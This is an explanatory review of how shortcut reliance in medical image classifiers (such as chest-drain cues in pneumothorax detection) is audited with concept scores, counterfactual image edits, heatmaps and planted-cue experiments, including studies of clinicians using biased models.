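The checks support ICON's ranking, but they also show that a tiny score can reflect a real dependence. The scan date had a share of only 0.4%, yet it had by far the strongest result in the conditional independence test. It was also one of the two concepts for which the researchers could not run the out-of-distribution test. Whether 0.4% matters depends on how the age estimate is used. The age gap is the estimate minus actual age, so it makes more sense to compare the 0.4% with the 23% of variance that age did not explain. The scan date accounts for nearly 2% of that remaining variance.

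### How a shortcut can hide behind the diagnosis

ICON's allocation rule prevents false alarms by giving shared variance to the strongest variable. The same rule can hide a real shortcut. Consider a model whose output is

output = 0.5 × (signs of disease) + 0.4 × (drain) + unrelated variation

Suppose that the signs match the diagnosis perfectly, that both variables have a standard deviation of 1, and that the unrelated variation has a variance of 0.23. The model clearly relies on drains, with almost as much weight as the signs of disease. Applying ICON's rule to the output gives these shares:

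| Correlation between drain and diagnosis in the auditing dataset | Drain | Diagnosis | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.30 | 19% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 74% | 23% |
| 0.98 | 0.6% | 77% | 22% |

The model is the same in every row. At a correlation of 0.90, the diagnosis is credited with nearly all the variance it shares with the drain, and an auditor could easily dismiss the remaining 3%.

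A small change in the model can reverse the result. If the weights were 0.4 for the signs and 0.5 for the drain, with the correlation still at 0.90, the drain would get 74% and the diagnosis 3%. The model would appear to rely almost entirely on drains, even though it still used the signs of disease.

ICON should therefore catch a shortcut that dominates the output, as the drain did in Kina and Petersen's classifier. It is most likely to miss a shortcut that has somewhat less influence than the core evidence and is strongly correlated with the diagnosis.

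Rane and colleagues' skin-lesion tests show that ICON avoids false alarms when the lens is strongly correlated with melanoma in the auditing dataset, but not that it still detects real shortcuts under that condition. When they audited models that had learned to use the lens, the correlation was only 0.30. When they raised it to 0.94, they audited only the clean model, for which a low score was correct.

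No rule for dividing shared variance between concepts fully solves this problem. If drains and pneumothorax always occur together in the auditing dataset, the images contain no information about which one the model uses. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide shared variance and that their rule is a convention suited to screening.

### Confirming a finding

Rane and colleagues recommend giving ICON every available labelled concept, including the outcome, and looking at the trend across several layers. They describe ICON as observational and advise auditors to confirm its findings with targeted tests, such as the two they used on the brain-age model.

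If auditors test only the concepts that ICON ranks highly, they will miss any shortcut that it ranks low. They should also test any cue that a doctor has reason to suspect, whatever its score.

The auditor can also run ICON again on a selection of images in which the cue and the diagnosis are uncorrelated. In the example above, this would raise the drain's share from 3% to 25%. This requires enough patients who break the usual pattern. With 250 X-rays split equally among the four combinations of drain and diagnosis, the auditor would need about 60 that show a drain without a pneumothorax.

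## How counterfactual tests measure reliance, and where they mislead

If an archive holds too few X-rays that show a drain without a pneumothorax, an auditor can edit images to make more and compare the model's output before and after each edit. Because the auditor changed the cue deliberately, the difference in output does not come from the correlation between drains and disease in the auditing dataset, though it can still come from a flaw in the edit.

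### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal effect of a concept C on a classifier f as:

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means setting the concept to "present" regardless of its original value. This differs from selecting images in which the concept is already present. Most X-rays that show a drain come from patients with a pneumothorax, but an auditor can insert a drain into any patient's X-ray.

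For a single image x, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use the difference:

Δ(x) = z(x) − z(x without the cue)

Here, z is the model's raw score for the class it predicted from the original image. These single-image values are worth keeping because large effects in opposite directions can average to nearly zero.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, so the causal concept effect was zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes TCAV as capturing only an association between concept and prediction. This is slightly unfair, because the association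 affects the score only if the CAV for "green" points towards "vertical".

The definition requires the auditor to change one concept and leave all the others alone, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. The effect also depends on how the auditor makes the images, so a pasted drain and a generated one may give different results.

### Ways to vary a cue

- *Insertion:* The auditor adds the cue to images that lack it, for example by pasting a drain into X-rays that the model labelled negative.
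- *Removal:* The auditor paints out the cue and fills the gap with plausible surroundings.
- *Swap:* The auditor exchanges the cues of two classes, for example by putting waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. This takes away evidence for one answer and adds evidence for the other, so it usually has a larger effect than removal alone.
- *Generated edit:* A generative model produces a new version of the image with the cue changed.
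- *Matched groups:* The auditor compares real images that differ in the cue but are otherwise as similar as possible.

Most recent generated edits use diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing noise. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses one to add or remove a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. The RadEdit method of Pérez-García and colleagues takes two masks, one for the region to change and one for the region to keep. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam.

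The RadEdit paper also tests a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative training X-rays came from different sources. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on ordinary test images. RadEdit was then used to remove the signs of COVID-19 from positive X-rays while keeping features of the source, such as the markers that show left and right. The classifier was right about only 5.5% of these 2,774 edited images. A second classifier, whose positive and negative training images came from the same source, scored 74.4% on ordinary test images and 76.0% on the edited ones. Poor editing is therefore unlikely to explain the first classifier's drop in accuracy.

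Comparing matched groups of patients avoids editing images but requires enough suitable patients. Pérez-García and colleagues' real test set had only 16 X-rays that showed a drain without a pneumothorax. If a classifier got eight of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Patients with drains tend to be sicker than those without and are more often in bed. Matching on age, sex and the direction of the X-ray helps, but the difference in output equals the drain's effect only if the groups are alike in everything else the model uses.

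### A worked example with drains

Suppose an auditor runs three tests on a pneumothorax classifier. In this invented example, the classifier's original prediction is correct for every X-ray.

| Edit | Starting images | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Paste in a drain | 100 negative X-rays without a drain | 62 |
| Paste in a neutral object of similar size and brightness | The same 100 X-rays | 4 |
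| Paint out the drain | 100 positive X-rays with a drain | 20 |

Pasting in any object covers some of the lung and may leave unnatural edges, which can change predictions on their own. The neutral object changed 4 predictions and the drain changed 62, so about 58 changes can be attributed to the drain. If the output counts as 1 for "pneumothorax" and 0 otherwise, the corrected causal concept effect is 0.58, with a margin of error of about 0.10 given the sample size. If the neutral object had changed 55 predictions, the auditor would have had little evidence that the model was responding to drains in particular.

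The choice of neutral object matters. A feeding tube might change many predictions too, which would suggest that the classifier relies on tubes in general.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for models that answer questions about photographs. The control runs images through the same editor used to remove objects, but with an instruction to preserve the content. Removing an object shifted the models' answers more than this reconstruction did. However, the control misses any flaw that appears only when the editor has to fill the gap left by a removed object.

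Inserting a drain changed many more predictions than removing one, because the positive X-rays also show signs of disease in the lungs. Suppose the drain adds 3.4 to the log-odds of pneumothorax in every image, and the classifier predicts pneumothorax when its probability is above 50%.

| | Evidence from the lungs | Probability without the drain | Probability with the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient | −2.0 | 12% | 80% |
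| Sick patient | +1.0 | 73% | 99% |

The drain has the same effect on both scores, but it changes only the healthy patient's diagnosis. A removal test that counted only changed diagnoses would therefore understate the classifier's reliance on drains, so the auditor should also record the change in score.

The two tests also correspond to different harms. Painting out the drain approximates a sick patient who arrives at the hospital untreated, so the classifier might miss about 20 in 100 such patients. Pasting one in approximates a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has a drain, and who would get a false alarm. The number from the painting-out test is smaller, but it is probably more important for an emergency department. That test needs its own control, such as painting out an equally large patch elsewhere. Even then the match is imperfect, because an untreated lung may look worse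 than one with a working drain.

### The theoretical case for direct testing

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, such as pixels or a patient's blood results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many such methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond if one input changed. Their main theorem has four conditions:

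- The method is *complete*: the attributions for an example add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data.
- The method is *linear*: if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user wants to know about.
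- The possible models include sufficiently flexible piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do.

SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used methods, are complete and linear. Under these conditions, any rule for judging the model from the attribution alone satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing already achieves equality. Both quantities refer to the worst case over all the possible models.

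An input's attribution under a complete method can differ from the effect of changing that input slightly. Suppose a model f has one input, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. A complete method must give that input an attribution of f(1) − f(0). If the output rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat, the attribution is 1, although small changes around the current value have no effect. If the output instead rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 just as the input reaches its current value, the attribution is 0, although the output is changing steeply there.

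A worst-case theorem may not describe the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions identified the inputs the networks were sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but no method did so on images.

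Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. For one input, they proved that n runs can give a specificity of 1 and:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here δ is the range of changes to the input, ε is the smallest change in output that counts, and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs can change together. With ten inputs, it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90% sensitivity.

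A drain is either present or absent, so one extra run per image is enough. But the proof assumes that the auditor can set the input to an exact value, which is easy for a pixel or a blood result and much harder for a drain in an X-ray.

The theorems cover input features, not directions in a layer's activations. TCAV also doesn't meet their conditions, because it uses a gradient with no baseline and is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is perfectly reliable for small enough changes, but adding a drain is not a small change.

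Schrouff and colleagues' combination of CAVs with integrated gradients comes closer to meeting the conditions. If we treat the layer's activations as the inputs and the CAV as one axis, the same argument seems to apply to small moves along the CAV. The argument does not affect their version that compares the output with and without part of the "drain" direction, because that score directly measures the change in question. The main case against concept attribution therefore rests on experiments such as the coloured bars, not on these theorems.

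### Edits that look wrong or change the wrong thing

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced an editor that adds signs of disease to chest X-rays from a text instruction. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the result.

In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), an experienced radiologist rated the realism of 70 edited mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were which, and often gave even the real ones middling scores. The edits left some perceptible differences and were lower in quality when the removed lesion was larger. Even a convincing image may contain traces of editing that a classifier responds to but no radiologist can see.

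Edits can also change more than the cue. When RoentMod was instructed to add a different condition, it also enlarged the heart in 35–50% of images for most conditions. Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod to test four existing models and found that adding one disease changed the models' predictions for all the others. They took this as a sign of shortcuts, but the inference is weak for an enlarged heart, because a model that reports one in these images may be right.

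Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, measured such side effects by gradually adding fluid around the lungs in X-ray images and using a separate classifier to score 14 other findings from 0 to 1. With an ordinary diffusion editor, the median shift in these scores was 0.46. Constraining the editor reduced it to 0.20, with almost no loss of control over the fluid. The findings most strongly associated with fluid in real X-rays tended to shift most.

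Unintended edits are a serious problem for shortcut tests, because the editor may have learned the same correlations as the classifier. An editor that removes a drain may also remove signs of the pneumothorax, making the classifier seem to rely on drains more than it does. Pérez-García and colleagues observed the reverse with LANCE, an editor that uses text instructions without masks. When they used it to remove a pneumothorax, it could also remove the drain. Goyal and colleagues had earlier warned that a generator used to add bicycles to a street might also add cars.

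An editor can also change too little. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) points out that copying the original image preserves everything else perfectly but makes no edit. When Xing and colleagues added or removed medical devices, a separate classifier detected the intended result in 72.9% of the images. If the other edits had no effect, a removal test that changed 20% of all predictions would have changed about 27% of the predictions on successfully edited images.

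Automatic checks can reject some bad edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the cue's region and little change outside it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* rejects an edit if more than 20% of the pixels change, or if less than half of the changed area belongs to the intended object. Its filters kept only 36% of the candidates from one collection and 41% from another. A manual check of 141 surviving examples found that the edit and its description were both correct in 88% of them. Strict filters may leave an unrepresentative sample, because small, isolated objects are easier to edit cleanly.

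### What "the same X-ray without the drain" means

A counterfactual image "without the drain" could show the same lungs with the tube erased, or the lungs as they would have looked if nobody had inserted a tube. These differ because a working drain re-expands the lung. A shortcut test needs the first version, because the second also changes the lungs, which are the core evidence.

Xing and colleagues' image editor can, for example, change the amount of fluid around the lungs while keeping the direction of the X-ray fixed. It can also let the fluid affect the direction. Very sick patients are less mobile, so they more often have their X-rays taken lying down.

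More data does not fully settle what the edited image should look like. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that two models can match on all the observed data and on which variables cause which, yet imply different counterfactual images. Xing and colleagues also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the image and the variables they edit. They acknowledge that this assumption is probably false for real data and cannot be tested with observational data.

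### Cues without edges or names

Some cues, such as age, sex, exposure and the scanner's image processing, are spread across the whole image. They have no outline to mask, so the editor has to redraw all of it.

Xing and colleagues edited images to change the direction of the X-ray. A separate classifier detected the new direction in 99.6% of the edited images but the original fluid status in only 73%, though some of those mismatches are probably the classifier's own errors. Xing and colleagues also trained a model without an artificial link, and its results can serve the same purpose as a neutral edit. The edits changed 11% of that model's predictions, compared with 47% for the model with the strongest link. The difference of 36 percentage points is a better estimate of the link's effect than 47%.

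Most counterfactual tests also require the auditor to name the cue first. Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) partly avoided this in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*. They built a model that both diagnoses and generates X-rays, then used it to turn an X-ray without a disease into one it would label as diseased. A radiologist looked for anything else that had appeared, such as drainage tubes or catheters.

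Three radiologists then looked for these features in real X-rays and found treatment-related ones in about 17% of the pneumothorax images and 82% of the heart failure images. This confirms that the associations exist in the data but does not measure how much the model relies on them. The method also uses a model built for the purpose, so it cannot be applied directly to a classifier a hospital has bought.

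### Testing an image and its text separately

Some medical models read an X-ray together with a written report, and a shortcut could be in either. Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, introduced, searches for small edits to the image and text that together change the prediction. It then runs the model on all four combinations of original and edited inputs. Let v be the log-odds of the original prediction:

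- image effect = v(original image, edited text) − v(both edited)
- text effect = v(edited image, original text) − v(both edited)
- interaction = v(both original) − v(both edited) − image effect − text effect

Suppose v is 3.0 with the original image and text, 2.5 when only the text is edited, −1.0 when only the image is edited, and −1.5 when both are edited. The image effect is 4.0, the text effect is 0.5 and the interaction is zero, so the prediction depends mainly on the image.

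A large image effect is normal for many diagnoses, so CMA flags a case only if its three effects are unusual compared with those of a reference group. Hasić and colleagues tested this with planted cues, including a hospital marker on 6% of the chest X-rays in one dataset. They evaluated only images where the model had followed the cue despite contradictory evidence.

| Review threshold | Image shortcuts flagged | Text shortcuts flagged | False alarms, digits | False alarms, chest X-rays |
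|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 73.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 81.0% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The text shortcuts were all in a dataset of handwritten digits with written records. The results are good, but the test was small, with at most 15 digit examples or 10 chest X-rays in each group. No false alarms in 10 X-rays is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in four.

CMA works without a named cue or access to the model's activations, so a hospital could use it on a purchased model that returns class scores. But the planted cues were rare, which made the model's dependence on them look unusual. In an archive where half the pneumothorax X-rays show a drain, a model's reliance on the drain would be typical. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that CMA may miss common shortcuts and flag legitimate but unusual cases.

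### Removing a cue after the model has processed it

Wang and Lu's experiment removes the cue from one location inside the network, not from the image. The finding in their paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, therefore doesn't necessarily undermine removal tests.

They ran a classifier on an image with a cue and on a version without it. They then replaced the first run's activations at the cue's location with those from the second run, one layer at a time, and calculated:

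share of the effect removed = [z(x) − z(after replacement)] / [z(x) − z(x without the cue)]

The replacement removed most of the cue's effect in early layers but stopped working in later ones, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Across two datasets and two types of network, the median point at which it stopped working was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

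The formula uses removing the cue from the image as its standard for comparison, so the experiment cannot show that such removal fails. It shows that an auditor who edits only the drain's location in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores drains. This is less of a problem for CAVs, which usually cover a whole layer. The experiment also does not show how common reliance is, because Wang and Lu kept only images in which removing the cue had a large enough effect.

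### How large an effect should be

Even a perfect counterfactual test shows only that a classifier relies on a cue, not that it is wrong to do so. In the invented archive, the correct weight for a drain was 3.4 overall and still 0.9 among untreated patients. Inserting a drain into the healthy patient's X-ray should therefore raise the probability of pneumothorax from 12% to about 25%. The classifier's 80% would be correct for a researcher searching the archive. It is far too high for an emergency department, but an effect of zero would also be wrong there.

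## Experiments with planted cues in image models

Nobody knows exactly how much a real pneumothorax classifier relies on drains, so there is no correct answer to check a concept score against, but planted cues provide one. Rane and colleagues tested ICON by planting a microscope lens and a timestamp. Four years earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had used planted cues to test TCAV, and they also considered an auditor who does not know which cue to look for.

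### Building models with a known fault

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting children's hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying ten breeds of dog. The hand dataset had 12,282 training images and the knee dataset had 5,778. They planted one of three cues at a time:

- a hospital tag reading "MGH"
- a distinctive pattern of vertical stripes
- a blur over the background of the image

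Each cue appeared only on training images of one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. The insertion test described in the first section was used to check whether a model had learned the shortcut. Its result, the *spurious score*, is the share of images initially placed in another class that the model moves to the cue's class when the cue is inserted. Faulty models scored above 0.85 and sound ones below 0.1.

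Those thresholds exclude classifiers with scores in between. In the last section's invented example, pasting in a drain changed 62 of 100 negative diagnoses. That classifier would have a spurious score of 0.62, so it would count as neither faulty nor sound. The results therefore concern models that depend almost entirely on a single artifact, and a weaker shortcut is probably harder to detect.

### What TCAV detected

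For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested six concepts, each an anatomical region that a radiologist would inspect to judge a child's age: three groups of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions. The researchers used 325 images per concept and trained each concept's linear classifier 100 times. They also tested the planted cues as concepts, then used a statistical test to compare the distributions of scores from faulty and sound models.

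| What the auditor tests | Tag | Stripes | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted cue itself | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Only the anatomical concepts | Missed | Missed | Missed |

TCAV also produced few false alarms, because its scores did not suggest that sound models relied on the cues.

The second row is more worrying for an auditor. A model that depended on the tag and one that did not had similar scores for wrists and finger joints. Adding more anatomical concepts would probably not help much, since TCAV tests each concept separately and none of them is the tag. The test may have missed a real difference between the models. But an auditor would have even less evidence than the researchers did, because a hospital that buys one classifier has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

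TCAV failed in a different way on blur, missing it even when the researchers tested for it specifically. Adding the blur had changed more than 85% of the eligible predictions. The networks may not have encoded blur along a single direction, or the CAVs may have captured something else about the blurred images. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The low rate of false alarms may not hold for drains. An experimenter can paste a tag onto any X-ray, so the example images don't need to have anything else in common. But X-rays with drains usually also show signs of disease, and concept scores are most prone to false alarms when two properties occur together.

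An auditor could instead let software propose the concepts. ACE, an extension of TCAV, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, so it could in principle find a tag that nobody listed. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step on images with planted cues, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

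### How heatmaps compared

The researchers ran similar tests on four kinds of heatmap. They compared pairs of heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and random images score close to 0. For a faulty model and an image with the tag, the ideal heatmap would highlight only the tag.

With the hand X-rays, plain-gradient heatmaps from the faulty models had a similarity of 0.65 to this ideal, compared with 0.56 for the sound models. With the dog photographs, the sound models scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the faulty ones. A bright tag on such a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on the tag. TCAV did better, since its scores separated the two kinds of model.

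On hand X-rays without a tag, the gradient heatmaps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use. But nothing about the difference indicated a tag, and the heatmaps of two sound models trained from different starting points might differ just as much.

### Whether people reject the faulty model

An explanation also has to change somebody's mind. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier and say how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants saw heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the predictions alone. These were the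 median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Warned participants who saw only predictions gave it a 4.

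Some of the effect may be general caution. Among people who saw TCAV scores, the warning lowered the median ratings of both the sound model and the faulty model by one point, so the gap between them did not grow. But warned participants who saw only predictions also gave the sound model a median of 3. Compared with that group, warned participants who saw TCAV scores rated the faulty model two points lower and the sound model the same. This is reasonably good evidence that TCAV helps people who know what they are looking for, although medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure.

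### Clinicians and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which tested whether clinicians notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. They saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

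Each clinician encountered a model with one of three biases, according to the trial record reproduced by Syfrah. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of at least 30. The third always predicted COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Age and body mass index can be real risk factors, but the filter was an artifact.

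Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy with predictions alone | Accuracy with predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of these. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study can't rule out either no effect or a moderate benefit.

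The heatmaps did show the problem. For the age bias, the researchers presented a model they had trained to predict age as a predictor of pneumonia. In one example, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. According to Jabbour, this happens because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that about two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so most of them were in a similar position to the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues had not warned.

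Heatmaps did similarly poorly in other research on clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians tend to rate heatmaps favourably, but that the most rigorous studies show less benefit. In one of these studies, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and only to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. Among the changes they made to their decisions because of an explanation, 31% were for the worse.

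None of this directly tests concept attribution. When a heatmap highlights the spine, the clinician still has to work out that the model is responding to age, whereas a concept score would be labeled "age". It is unclear whether that label would have protected the clinicians in Jabbour's study. They also had a different job from an auditor, who can examine many patients and run further tests before deciding about the model. The study is strong evidence against deploying a doubtful model and relying on its users to catch the shortcut from heatmaps.

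### Information that people cannot see

People may fail to find a model's fault because an explanation contains no trace of it, or because they cannot recognise the trace. To separate these possibilities, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to decide from an explanation whether the model was faulty.

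They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. Their planted cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. The reader learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they then tested it on explanations of the other 60. Its accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*, where 0.5 is chance. These are the ranges across the three cues:

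| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All three kinds of explanation contained some information about the fault. With the three-dimensional shapes, the reader was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to a different class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have let a person detect the fault.

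Concept extraction had the lowest score in five of the six combinations of dataset and cue. The tested method, which was not TCAV, reads concepts from the model's activations, so it measures whether the model encodes a cue, not whether the output depends on it. It could still separate the models to some extent, because a faulty model uses the cue and is therefore more likely to encode it clearly, while a sound model can learn to ignore it.

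To test how much such a method could achieve, Cardozo and colleagues simulated an idealised concept extractor that always reported the cue when a faulty model saw it and never reported it for a sound model. The reader was right every time on images with the cue and at chance on images without it, for an overall score of 0.75. Even a perfect extractor for "stripe" can't help the reader tell a faulty model from a sound one when the image has no stripe.

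Real concept extraction scored 0.56 to 0.65, slightly better than chance, on images with neither the cue nor the cue's class. Learning a shortcut may therefore change how a network represents unrelated images. If so, the scores for wrists and finger joints in a faulty hand classifier might differ by too little for Adebayo and colleagues' test to detect.

An auditor could not easily use this information, because the reader had learned from 70 models that rely on a stripe, and collecting those models requires already knowing to look for stripes. A reader trained on several known cues would be far more useful if it could recognise an unfamiliar one, but the experiment did not test this.

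Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier similarity measures. "Heatmaps" they made entirely of noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the result must depend on the type of noise or how the index is calculated. A similarity of 0.65 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for the same kind of explanation. Accuracy at telling faulty models from sound ones is a better measure for comparing methods because it has a clear baseline.

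### More encouraging results from chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about heatmaps. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted one of three realistic artifacts: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting strip that covered the bottom of the image. The artifact appeared on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images with the condition. The test images had the same mix, and the classifiers' AUC rose towards 1 as the artifact became more common. An auditor who compared the models by AUC alone would therefore have preferred the most compromised one.

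Their main measure was the share of the artifact that the heatmap highlighted:

confounder sensitivity = (artifact pixels among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution) / (all artifact pixels)

They also compared heatmaps of the same X-ray with and without the artifact, which should differ if the model relies on it. They scored only images where adding the artifact changed the prediction.

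SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. Attri-Net is a classifier that predicts from maps of the relevant regions, so the explanation is part of the model. SHAP, which here estimated the contribution of whole image patches, found the tag extremely well but had trouble with the bright lines, probably because its patches can cover a small tag completely but do not fit long, thin lines. Gradient-based heatmaps did badly. One of them, guided backpropagation, highlighted the artifact about equally whether or not the training data had contained it.

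That last result agrees with Adebayo and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation was the best of their four heatmap methods at highlighting a known tag but also among the worst for false alarms. Its high detection score is of little use if sound models get similar scores.

### Why the conclusions differ

The three papers use the word "detect" for different achievements.

| | Adebayo and colleagues | Cardozo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
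|---|---|---|---|
| What judged the explanation | Similarity measures, statistical tests and 200 people | A trained classifier | Overlap with the artifact |
| What the judge had to go on | The cue's identity in some tests, no warning in others | Explanations of 140 models, half with the same fault | The artifact's exact position |
| Images | With and without the cue | With and without the cue | Only those where the artifact changed the prediction |
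| Concept method | TCAV | Concept extraction | None |

Given these differences, the results are compatible with each other and with the finding that people without a warning failed to reject the faulty model. Sun and colleagues show that some heatmaps highlight an artifact when it is in the image and the model relies on it. They left testing SHAP and Attri-Net on people for future work. Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations can contain information about a fault even when the cue is absent, but extracting that information takes a specially trained reader.

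The choice of images matters because a heatmap can only highlight what is in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch the researchers had added to its training images. The network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A heatmap of that photograph could not reveal the cause, because the patch was not there. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction back to an influential training image and marking the pixels that mattered in it.

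The same limitation would apply to a heatmap of an X-ray from an untreated patient whose pneumothorax the classifier misses because there is no drain. A concept score has some advantage here, since an auditor can calculate the classifier's sensitivity to "drain" for an X-ray without one.

An auditor browsing heatmaps of tagged X-rays might notice a bright tag without having thought of it beforehand, whereas TCAV only scores a tag if somebody has chosen to test for it. It would be sensible to use a heatmap method with few false alarms to suggest cues, and then test each one with a concept method such as TCAV.

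### A shortcut of increasing strength

Adebayo and colleagues compared models at two extremes, while *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the shortcut in steps. The paper introduced a method that finds images containing a concept, hides the region where the concept appears, and records the change in the model's output. A separate model trained on images and text locates the concept from a written description, so the auditor doesn't need labelled examples or access to the activations.

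The researchers planted a coloured block on the training images, with a different colour for each class. They trained eleven classifiers for each of two image collections, with the block on 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the images. For each classifier, they calculated the loss of accuracy when the blocks were missing:

accuracy gap = (accuracy on images without blocks) − (accuracy on images with blocks at the training rate)

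The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifier depends more on the blocks. The next step was to score a fixed list of genuine concepts, such as features of a face, and average the absolute scores. If a classifier uses the blocks in place of genuine concepts, this average should fall as the gap does, producing a positive correlation between the two.

| Method | Faces (CelebA) | Objects and scenes (COCO-Stuff) |
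|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |

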